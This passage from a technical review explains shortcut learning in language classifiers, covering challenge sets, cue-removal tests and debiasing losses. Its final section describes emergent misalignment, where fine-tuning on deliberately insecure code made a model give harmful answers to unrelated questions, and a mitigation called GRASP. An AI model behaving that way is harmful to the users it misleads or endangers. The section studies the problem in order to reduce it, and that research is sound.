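attributionᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × (1/*m*) Σₖ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ, with the gradient taken at *b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*) for *k* = 1 to *m*.

With enough steps, the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), so the method divides the whole change in output among the inputs. However, two models that work differently can have the same attributions. For example, two models might estimate the probability of a contradiction from two inputs, where *x*₁ is 1 if the hypothesis contains "never" and *x*₂ is 1 if the premise says that the event happened. The first model outputs *x*₁*x*₂ and the second outputs (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. When both inputs are 1, both models output 1, and integrated gradients assigns one half to each input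 in both models. If the premise doesn't mention the event, the first model's output falls to 0, while the second's falls only to 0.5 because the hypothesis still contains "never". Only the second model has a shortcut, but the attributions don't reveal it.

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, developed an automatic search that tries to separate shortcuts from other important words. It has three steps:

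1. Find the words that get the most attention when BERT computes the vector for the classification head, with a penalty for rare words. (Integrated gradients worked about as well here.)
2. Apply the same model to a second dataset and keep the words that are much more important in the first. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in reviews of films.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms and keep it if the model's accuracy changes noticeably. This is meant to filter out words such as "delicious", which matter in only one dataset but for a good reason.

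Three annotators then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences that contained it. If it didn't, it counted as a true shortcut. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

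But the annotators could judge only whether a word should matter, not how much it mattered to the model. The kitchen words included "utensils" and brand names such as "Pyrex", which don't determine a reviewer's opinion. Yet when Wang and colleagues masked the shortcut words at test time, accuracy on the reviews that contained them barely changed, from 99.15% to 99.21%. Masking corrected some errors but evidently caused almost as many new ones. The model had given these words a lot of attention, but most of its correct answers didn't depend on them.

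The search finds a strong cue when there is one. Other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from a set of surgeons' and physicians' biographies, so gender predicted occupation. Six of the ten words Wang and colleagues ranked highest were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs". The other four included "been" and "reviews", which are hard to explain as cues for either occupation.

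### Challenge sets and contrast sets

A challenge set tests the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on a method for measuring importance. To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each of three overlap rules. The rule gives the correct answer for only five of the ten. For example, one template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", which doesn't entail "The actor ran." Each template produced 1,000 pairs.

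Templates let researchers rule out other explanations for an error. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which every noun goes plausibly with every verb. Otherwise, a model could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without comparing it to the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test requires. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction.

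Suppose a model answers "entailment" for a share *a* of the true entailments and a share *b* of the non-entailments. As the two halves are the same size,

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

A score of 50% therefore means that *a* = *b*, so the model answers "entailment" equally often whether or not that answer is correct. The model could give it always, never or at random.

Scores for individual HANS templates give more detail. BERT correctly rejected 49% of the hypotheses that repeated the "if" clause of a conditional premise, but none of those that repeated the main clause. For example, it inferred from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced. It may have learned that a clause after "if" isn't entailed, without learning how conditionals work. However, 1,000 sentences from one template are nearly the same test repeated, so HANS provides much less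 independent evidence than its size suggests.

To build a contrast set, researchers instead edit real test examples slightly so that the correct label changes, then compare the model's answers before and after the edit. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises work this way. Topic, length and style stay nearly the same within each pair, so they can't explain a difference in accuracy. As in Niven and Kao's test with negated claims, a model that relies only on a cue the edit left unchanged gets at most one example in each pair right. But people have to write and check the edits, and errors on the edited examples may still have causes other than the suspected cue.

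### Similar runs with different shortcuts

A challenge-set score from one training run may not hold for the next. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI with three random seeds. Accuracy on MNLI averaged 84.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On the HANS pairs where general word overlap misleads, accuracy averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. These figures imply that the best run got about a fifth of the pairs right and the worst at most 4%. RoBERTa-base averaged 80.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

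MNLI accuracy can't detect these differences because the relevant examples are rare. Tu and colleagues counted 727 training pairs out of 392,702 (0.19%) that have complete overlap but aren't entailments. If the validation data has the same share, a model that gets all of them right will score only 0.19 points higher than one that gets all of them wrong. Scores ordinarily vary by about that much between seeds. The training loss also only slightly favors one solution over the other, so small differences in starting weights or example order may determine which one a run reaches.

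Training length also matters. With the batch sizes Ravuru and Srivastava list, five epochs come to about 1,900 updates for BERT and 4,400 for RoBERTa, compared with 36,800 in the original BERT recipe. Models tend to learn from counterexamples late in training, so the short run may partly explain BERT's low score, and RoBERTa's advantage may come partly from having more than twice as many updates.

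### Removing cues from real examples

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava developed, searches a dataset for cues and then tests whether a trained model uses them. A later stage also retrains the model to reduce its reliance on them. The search and the tests have four steps:

- **Proposing cues.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. Each comes with a line of Python code that checks whether a sentence pair has the pattern. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. Of the 625 proposals, 172 remain after faulty code and duplicates have gone.
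- **Checking the data.** Of the patterns whose association with a label holds in two separate parts of the data, the method keeps the ten with the highest combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
- **Screening the model.** The third step looks at training pairs that have the cue but not the label associated with it. If the model wrongly predicts that label more often for these pairs than for pairs without the cue, it may be relying on the cue, though the two sets of pairs may also differ in other ways. All ten cues passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa.
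- **Removing the cue.** GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. The Python code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended label. The effect of the cue is then the average change in the model's probability for the associated label,

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited pair) − *p*(label | original pair).

The method counts a cue as used if this probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. Nine of the ten cues met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa, in all three runs of each. The table shows six of the ten cues. Precision is the share of pairs with the cue that have the associated label, which would be about 33% by chance.

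| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Precision | Change in BERT's probability | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 39% | −15.0 points | both |
| More than half of the words shared | entailment | 3.2 | 54% | −13.2 points | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 60% | −11.1 points | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 53% | −7.9 points | both |
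| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 72% | −6.8 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 83% | −7.4 points | neither |

Sharing more than two words predicts entailment poorly and is the weakest predictor in the table, yet removing this cue had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of entailment by 15 points. The size of the edits may partly explain this. Words such as "the" count as shared, so GPT-4o often has to reword most of the sentence to leave only two shared words. Even a model that understands both sentences may be less certain after so much rewording. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't keep everything else about the text constant.

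Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the MNLI edits and found that 45 had clearly kept it. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If 10% of the labels had changed, even a perfect classifier's probability for the original label would fall by up to 10 points on average, which is larger than several of the reported effects.

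Testing both models on the same edits partly controls for this. For the fifth cue in the table, RoBERTa's probability hardly changed, while BERT's fell by 6.8 points. If the edits had changed many labels, RoBERTa's probability should have fallen too. This comparison doesn't work as a control for the word-overlap cues, because removing them affected both models. A better control would be edits of similar size that leave the cue in place.

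When an example contains several of the cues, GPT-4o tries to remove them all at once. In one example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may do so, because "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says that they cannot take this form because the style is unknown. This edit counts as removing four cues, including the last one in the table.

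The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each cue contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava note. Of the nine verified cues, three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words such as "never", and one is about length, so they aren't nine separate shortcuts. The edited hypothesis about Nepal still contains a negation because "cannot" isn't on the method's list of negation words. A model that responds to negation in general could also respond to "cannot", so an edit like this may understate the model's reliance on negation.

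Removing cues together can change whether a cue passes the test. All ten cues found in CivilComments passed when GPT-4o removed them jointly. When it removed one cue at a time, interjections no longer passed for BERT, although the joint edits had lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 points.

The last cue in the table has an odds ratio of 10 but counts as unused by both models. Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this cue is a poor example because the test had only 27 pairs, and BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for some cues counted as used. The shifts varied so much between pairs that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 2.

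Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%, which appears to assume a 5% significance level. At the 1% level the method uses, the chance would be about 14%. A reliable test would need roughly 120 pairs.

The method found no shortcuts in two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where the candidate cues were sentiment words such as "excellent", "worst" and "stupid". Five cues in SST-2 and eight in IMDB had enough examples to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words express what the task measures. They conclude that the model has learned to ignore the words as surface cues.

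The test can't support that conclusion. Each edit has to keep the review's sentiment, so the rewritten text must still express the same opinion in other words. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens and usually contain plenty of other evidence. A model that did nothing but count positive and negative words could therefore pass, as long as it knew more of them than the few on each list. Erasing the corresponding directions from BERT's vectors lowered its IMDB accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%, so the model evidently depends on related information. (Erasure is a much cruder intervention than deleting a few words, and this whole experiment used one model and one seed.)

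The results on toxic comments also conflict with this explanation. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" count as a verified shortcut there, with the largest effect of all ten cues, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as praise is part of what makes a review positive. The method measures how much the model's answer depends on a pattern. Someone still has to judge whether that dependence is a mistake, as Eisenstein argued about correlations in data.

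Finally, the method can find only patterns that a line of code can detect. It would probably miss a writing style or a topic, such as those in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

### Larger models

Challenge sets can also test models that answer from a prompt without fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compiled the Shortcut Suite and used it to test eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and three sizes of Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

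The suite contains 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three overlap rules, and three altered versions of the MNLI pairs. One adds a statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, another repeats an irrelevant phrase five times, and the third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the ordinary pairs. It correctly labelled every non-entailment pair that tested general word overlap, where fine-tuned BERT usually fails, but only 73.5% of those where the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise. Adding the irrelevant negation lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs to 54.3%. GPT-4 predicted contradiction more often on these pairs, which suggests that it was responding to the negation. But the test assumes that the addition never changes the label, and a careful reader might call the new hypothesis neutral because the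 premise doesn't mention colours.

Yuan and colleagues report that asking models to reason step by step notably reduced their reliance on shortcuts. GPT-4 did improve on one part of HANS. When the hypothesis was a complete grammatical unit of the premise, its accuracy on non-entailments rose from 80% to 94%, while its accuracy on entailments stayed at about 96%.

Reasoning made the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answer "entailment" less often, but did not make it any better at telling when that answer was correct. Its accuracy on the same kind of non-entailments rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, which the paper presents as an improvement of 40.9 points. But its accuracy on the entailments fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the average of the two was about 48% both with and without reasoning.

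More recently, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery half of their method to RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score chatbot answers. In one part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being the rejected answer. They didn't test any model on these cues, so this result shows only a correlation in the data.

### Checking a classifier that reached 95% in one epoch

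Suppose a fine-tuned encoder reaches 95% validation accuracy in its first epoch. The following checks would help show whether a shortcut is responsible:

1. **Compare the score with simple baselines.** If the most-common-label rule, or a weak classifier trained on single words, part of the input or metadata, also gets close to 95%, the score is no evidence that the encoder has learned the task.
2. **Score the counterexamples separately.** Do this for each likely cue. With 100 counterexamples, the standard error is at most 5 points. If there are only a handful, write more.
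3. **Repeat the run.** Train with at least five seeds and report the counterexample score for each, as well as the average. Score the counterexamples several times during the first epoch and again after later epochs, to see whether the model follows the cue at first and corrects itself later.
4. **Edit real examples.** Take about 100 validation examples and make three versions of each. Remove the cue but keep the label in the first, change the label but keep the cue in the second, and make an unrelated edit of similar size in the third. Have someone label all of them without seeing the intended answers. The model probably relies on the cue if removing it lowers the probability of the label clearly more than the unrelated edit does, or if the model keeps its old answer when only the label has changed.
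5. **Add the cue to other classes.** Removing a cue may have little effect when the text contains other evidence for the same label. Inserting it into examples with a different label, without changing their meaning, tests whether the cue can override that evidence, as the quotation mark did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

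## Changing the training loss to discourage shortcuts

In ordinary training, the many examples that agree with a cue outweigh the few that contradict it. Researchers have tried to correct this without collecting new data or changing the encoder. Some methods change how much each example counts or how confident the model is trained to be about it. Others restrict how an update can change the weights. Most were designed for cues that are already identified, but a few rely only on the observation that shortcuts tend to be easy to learn.

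### Bias-only models

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a bias-only model to predict the label from only the suspected cue, such as the words that a premise and hypothesis share. They then freeze it, use its probabilities to correct the main model's training, and discard it before testing.

One possible correction, reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by 1 − *b*, where *b* is the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label. Suppose there are two labels and the cue is right in 900 of 1,000 examples, so the bias-only model gives the label the cue predicts a probability of 0.9. The 900 examples where the cue is right then get a weight of 0.1 each, and the 100 where it is wrong get 0.9 each. Both groups have a total weight of 90, so the cue no longer predicts the label in the weighted data.

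Reweighting balances the labels less well when there are three of them. Clark and colleagues added one of three tokens to the start of each MNLI hypothesis, chosen so that it matched the label only 3% of the time. Such a token nearly rules out one label and leaves the other two equally likely. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting worked poorly. By the formula, reweighting would raise the share of examples with the nearly ruled-out label from 3% to only about 5.5%, and balance requires a third.

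Their main proposal, a product of experts, handles this case better. It multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̂ⱼ = *p*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / Σₖ *p*ₖ*b*ₖ,

where *p* is the main model's probability and *b* the bias-only model's. Training minimises −log p̂ for the correct label but updates only the main model.

For example, if the bias-only model gives three labels the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the main model gives them (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the products are 0.36, 0.015 and 0.015, which rescale to about (0.92, 0.04, 0.04). An update raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to one minus that label's combined probability. If the first label is correct, the increase is proportional to 0.08, compared with 0.6 in ordinary training, so the example hardly trains the main model. If the second label is correct, the increase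 is proportional to 0.96, compared with 0.7.

In the two-weight model, this removes the cue's early advantage. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the combined model starts with a probability of 0.9 for the correct label on ordinary examples and 0.1 on counterexamples. The average push on the cue's weight is then β_s(0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or zero. The core feature's weight still gets a push of 0.18β_c, but this is about a third of the usual 0.5β_c, so the main model learns the real task more slowly at first.

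The method has a justification in probability theory. If the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives

*p*(label | cue, rest) ∝ *p*(label | rest) × *p*(label | cue) / *p*(label).

The bias-only model supplies *p*(label | cue). Fitting the product to the labels should therefore leave *p*(label | rest) to the main model. (Clark and colleagues leave out the division by *p*(label), which makes no difference on MNLI because its three labels are equally common.)

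They also tested a version of MNLI that violates the independence assumption. The token at the start of the hypothesis was a good cue in 80% of the examples and random in the rest, and a token at the end indicated which was the case. The bias-only model saw only the first token, so it was confident even when that token was random. The main model learned to compensate by lowering its own probability for the label that the bias-only model favored. At test time, without the bias-only model, the main model used the cue in reverse, giving that label an average probability of 22.5% when an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

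Their remedy, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model for each input *x*:

p̂ = softmax(log *p* + *g*(*x*) log *b*),

where *g*(*x*) is never negative and comes from the main model's last hidden layer. In the same experiment, *g* was close to 0 when the first token was random and averaged 1.9 otherwise. The average probability for the indicated label was 34.5%, about right. However, the main model can also set *g* to zero everywhere and learn the cue itself, which sometimes happened on other data. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the bias-only model's contribution from becoming too uniform.

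Those experiments with planted tokens used a recurrent network. For BERT-base, Ravuru and Srivastava report that a product of experts raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8% and lowered it on MNLI by no more than 1.2 points. Their bias-only model used the cues that had passed their editing test. The gain on HANS is substantial, but accuracy there had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across only three seeds.

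On CivilComments, the same method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%, but the result depended heavily on the choice of cues. With a simpler list of only insults, worst-group accuracy reached 69.3%. The original list included identity terms. Compared with the insult list, it led the model to flag fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities but miss more toxic ones. A bias-only model doesn't show how far the main model should discount a cue that is sometimes informative.

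*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020) takes a closely related approach, but trains the bias-only and main models together instead of in two stages. Researchers still have to choose which inputs the bias-only model receives.

### Weak models that need no named cue

A bias-only model can also see the whole input but have limited training or capacity. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train theirs briefly on a small sample of the data, and Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2021) use a much smaller network than the main model. Both groups expect these limits to make the model learn mostly shortcuts, and they use its predictions to correct the main model as before.

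*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains one model in a way that exaggerates its biases, and trains a second model with more weight on the examples that the first gets wrong.

All three depend on the cue being easier to learn than the core feature. That seems reasonable for word overlap and sentence structure, but less so for sentiment. A small network will quickly learn that "excellent" goes with positive reviews, and a product of experts would then discount those reviews just as it discounts shortcut examples. The weak model may also miss the cue if it is too weak, but if it is too strong, it learns the task, and the main model trains mostly on ambiguous and mislabelled examples.

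In their 2022 survey, Du and colleagues argue that assumptions like these identify only some of a dataset's biases, which could explain the limited gains, since a model that stops using one shortcut can still use another.

### Softened targets

LTGR, the training method for which Du and colleagues developed their "shortcut degree", changes the answers that the model learns from. It starts by training a teacher in the ordinary way and giving each training example a shortcut degree *b* between 0 and 1. A student with the same architecture then learns from softened versions of the teacher's probabilities:

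*s*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ^(1−b) / Σₖ *p*ₖ^(1−b).

With *b* = 0, the probabilities are unchanged, and with *b* = 1 they become equal. With *b* = 0.5, the formula takes square roots, so (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.68, 0.16, 0.16).

The student's loss gives these softened probabilities a weight of 0.8 and the true label a weight of 0.2. If the first label is correct, the combined target is about (0.74, 0.13, 0.13), so training pushes the student's confidence down whenever it rises above 74%. Even with *b* = 1, the target would be (0.47, 0.27, 0.27), so the correct label would still have the highest probability. This helps explain why BERT's accuracy on MNLI didn't fall (84.4%, compared with 84.2% for ordinary training).

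LTGR raised accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 58.0%, and on Gururangan and colleagues' "hard" part of MNLI from 75.4% to 77.1%. It also raised accuracy from 54.0% to 57.9% on the challenge set for FEVER, the fact-checking dataset. That set pairs each telltale word with both supported and refuted claims.

But when Du and colleagues shuffled the shortcut degrees among the training examples as a control, BERT still scored 55.3% on HANS. More than half of the gain therefore appeared without any information about which examples involve shortcuts. Softening the targets may help by itself, or this part of the gain may be noise, since each figure is an average of only three runs. The shuffled version did worse than ordinary training on the hard part of MNLI (73.7%), so the degrees seem to carry some useful information.

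LTGR only partly corrected DistilBERT's reliance on the planted quotation mark, which had made it label every marked pair as entailment. After LTGR, the model correctly labelled 30.5% of the marked contradictions and 17.5% of the marked neutral pairs, but the mark still determined most of its answers. A softened target lowers the student's confidence in an example as a whole, and nothing in the loss specifies which word to rely on less, so the student may become less confident in the core feature too.

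### Less weight for telltale words

Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, calculate weights directly from word counts, without a second model. In their analysis of a Chinese question-matching dataset, LCQMC, a word counts as biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of the examples containing it have the same label. Each biased word gets a score,

*b*_w = (largest share with one label) + α × (frequency of the word),

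where α sets how much frequency matters. An example's score *b*ₑ is usually the average for its biased words. (When a word and the amount of word overlap point to different labels, the method uses the lowest word score instead.) The weight of the example's loss is then

1 − β × (*b*ₑ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

With β = 0.5, for instance, the weights would run from 0.5 to 1. Examples without biased words keep a weight of 1.

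The improvements are modest. BERT's accuracy rose from 87.2% to 87.9% on LCQMC and from 68.0% to 69.2% on DuQM, a harder question-matching test. Its accuracy on HANS rose from 57.7% to 59.3% after training on SNLI, but only from 52.0% to 52.2% after training on MNLI. The MNLI gain was so small because only 993 of the 392,702 training examples contained a biased word, and even "never" fell well short of the 80% threshold for counting as biased.

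Rare words also meet the threshold too easily. About 58% of the LCQMC pairs have one label and 42% the other, so a word that occurs in three unrelated examples has a 27% chance (0.58³ + 0.42³) of appearing with the same label in all three.

A more basic problem is that the weight doesn't depend on whether the word points to the correct label. The Chinese word for "handy" occurs in 35 LCQMC examples, 33 of which have the same label. If it is the only biased word in them, all 35 get the same lower weight, including the two counterexamples, so the word still agrees with the label 94% of the time in the weighted data. In the two-weight model, this method makes a cue rarer but no less reliable, whereas reweighting by 1 − *b* makes it less reliable.

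### Minimising the loss of the worst group

When every training example has a group label, training can target the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the highest average loss of any group:

minimise over the weights θ: max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

Sagawa and colleagues were testing this method when they measured BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI. Their algorithm gives every group a weight *q*, multiplies that weight by e^(η × loss) after each step, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Groups with a high loss therefore gain influence gradually, and the algorithm doesn't jump from one group to another. Here is one such step for four groups like those in the earlier table of toxic comments, with η = 1, which is much larger than the values used in practice.

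| Group | Share of the data | Loss | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, identity mentioned | 45% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Toxic, no identity | 5% | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Not toxic, identity mentioned | 5% | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Not toxic, no identity | 45% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Harmless comments that mention an identity make up 5% of the data but now have 42% of the weight.

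On large networks, Group DRO fails unless something stops the model from fitting the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT fitted every training group almost perfectly, which left hardly any loss to reduce, but it still failed on new examples that contradicted the shortcut. Combining Group DRO with early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on a natural language inference task and two image tasks.

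In ordinary training, early stopping can end a run before the model has learned much from the counterexamples. But group DRO makes the model learn from them sooner, and stopping early then keeps it from memorising them.

The method's main drawback is that it needs group labels. CivilComments includes them, but most datasets don't, and groups based on one cue don't protect against shortcuts that use another.

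SCER, a newer method, combines a loss for the worst group with a penalty on certain directions in the model's vectors. Ravuru and Srivastava used it to train BERT on MNLI, grouping examples only by whether they contained a negation word. Accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap, still rose from 52.4% to 59.6%. This may mean that discouraging reliance on one cue sometimes reduces reliance on another, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the standard deviation was 2.9 points over three seeds.

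### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces group labels with a model's own mistakes. The procedure is short:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited time.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model from the original starting point, counting each listed example several times.

The listed examples stand in for the counterexamples, so the method works only if the first model has learned the cue and little else. In the two-weight model with 5% counterexamples, this is true from step 1 to step 21. The model misclassifies every counterexample during those steps, and counting each one 19 times would balance the data exactly. At step 22, the model classifies every example correctly, so the list is empty.

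In real runs, it is harder to tell when to stop training the first model. Ravuru and Srivastava left this method out of their CivilComments experiments because their ordinary BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong. That was too few for the second round to converge in their set-up. A first model trained for less time would have made more mistakes. Liu and colleagues did report results on CivilComments, so the dataset probably isn't the obstacle.

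Mistakes also include mislabelled examples. Tänzer and colleagues found that a model fits these among the last, so step 3 could multiply the labelling errors along with the counterexamples. This may be one reason why, in Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI runs, accuracy on SNLI, which tests the same task on image captions, fell from 80.1% to 75.4% for BERT and from 84.3% to 81.9% for RoBERTa.

A similar technique trains a fine-tuned model further on "forgettable" examples, which are those it learned and then forgot. Du, Yan and colleagues tried this on SNLI, where BERT forgot 55,696 examples and RoBERTa-large forgot 37,466. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, but RoBERTa's rose by only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that smaller models benefit more because they forget more.

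### Features that work equally well everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which a spurious cue's reliability differs. The idea is that a core feature should predict the label equally well in each environment, whereas a spurious correlation often won't. IRM doesn't require the cues to be listed or labelled.

In the version that people usually train, the model's scores are multiplied by a number *w*, which stays fixed at 1. The loss is

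Σₑ [ *R*ₑ + λ × (d*R*ₑ/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ],

where *R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*. The derivative measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if all the scores were a little larger or smaller. The penalty is zero only if the current scores are already the right size in every environment.

Suppose a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in environment A and 70% in B. A model that uses only the cue and gives its answers a probability of 0.8 has the right confidence on average, but is underconfident in A and overconfident in B. The derivative is −0.14 in A and +0.14 in B. Squaring these and multiplying by λ = 100 adds about 1.9 to the loss in each environment, almost four times the average loss of 0.5. A model with the same confidence that used a core feature that is right 80% of the time in both environments would have no penalty.

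Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested this on book reviews, news articles and film plots in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). They created spurious correlations in three ways: inserting a token determined by the label, having a hidden variable influence both the label and the inserted token, and keeping more of the examples in which an existing feature agreed with the label. Each correlation was stronger in one of the two training environments and reversed in the final test.

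IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on the reversed test in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was on film plots with label-dependent tokens, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training set, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. Its advantage tended to grow with the difference between the environments. If the environments don't differ, the penalty can't be used to identify unstable features.

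They found a similar pattern with gender, a naturally occurring cue, in a set of biographies. For each of ten pairs of professions, one typically male and one typically female, they sampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. When the stereotype was reversed at test time, accuracy averaged 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, than for very different ones, such as rapper and nurse, because the model relies less on gender when the text makes the professions easy to tell apart.

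An experiment with actors' names shows a drawback of a strong penalty. The researchers linked Morgan Freeman with positive film reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones, then tested the model on each review with no name, with the matching name and with the misleading name.

| Training | No name | Matching name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

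IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on reviews that had none. With a weaker penalty (λ = 10), overall accuracy in the test was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the names had more influence.

All of these experiments kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear head, so that only the loss differed between the methods. People normally fine-tune the whole encoder, which could undermine the penalty in the same way as it undermines Group DRO. If the model fits every training example with near certainty, changing *w* slightly barely affects the loss, and the penalty approaches zero whatever features the model uses.

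Finding suitable environments is also difficult. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study that found little benefit from treating MNLI's text genres as environments, but got better results with environments constructed to differ in a known bias. One likely reason the genres helped little is that hypothesis writers had much the same habits in every genre, so their cues were about equally reliable throughout. IRM cannot distinguish such cues from the core feature, because both appear invariant.

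### Removing a direction from the gradient

The methods described so far all need variation in the data, either counterexamples or environments that differ. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRASP, a method for text-generating models that is meant for datasets without this variation. Its main application is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions.

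Gilligan-Lee and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning. The training code came from a prompt that asked for deliberately concealed flaws, so every example combines the task with the character of a malicious programmer, and the model learns both. They point to an earlier experiment in which the same kind of code, presented as teaching material, didn't cause broad misalignment. Their interpretation stretches the usual meaning of a shortcut, because the malicious character isn't a cue in the input that predicts a label. But the underlying problem is the same as in a dataset where a cue has no counterexamples.

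GRASP has three stages:

- **An ordinary LoRA run.** Fine-tune the model and record the correction ΔW that it learns for each weight matrix.
- **The strongest direction.** For each ΔW, calculate the pair of unit vectors *u* and *v* for which *u*ᵀΔW*v* is largest. The matrix *uv*ᵀ is the single pattern that accounts for most of the change.
- **A restricted run.** Discard the correction and start again. At every step, subtract from the gradient *G* its component along that pattern, so that *G* becomes *G* − (*u*ᵀ*Gv*)*uv*ᵀ.

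In a 2 × 2 example with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), the pattern is the top right entry of the matrix. A gradient with rows (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.4) would become (0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.4). That entry keeps its pretrained value during fine-tuning, apart from a small change caused by the way the optimiser rescales updates.

In a 32-billion-parameter code model, 4.0% of the coherent answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, and none were after fine-tuning with GRASP. The test had 800 answers, so it could easily miss a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The GRASP-trained model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of the task prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a small model trained to give bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 2.7% to 0.5%, a difference of fewer than 20 answers.

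A third experiment used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics was 33.6% before fine-tuning, 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.7% with GRASP. The financial content of the answers scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the advice less substantial.

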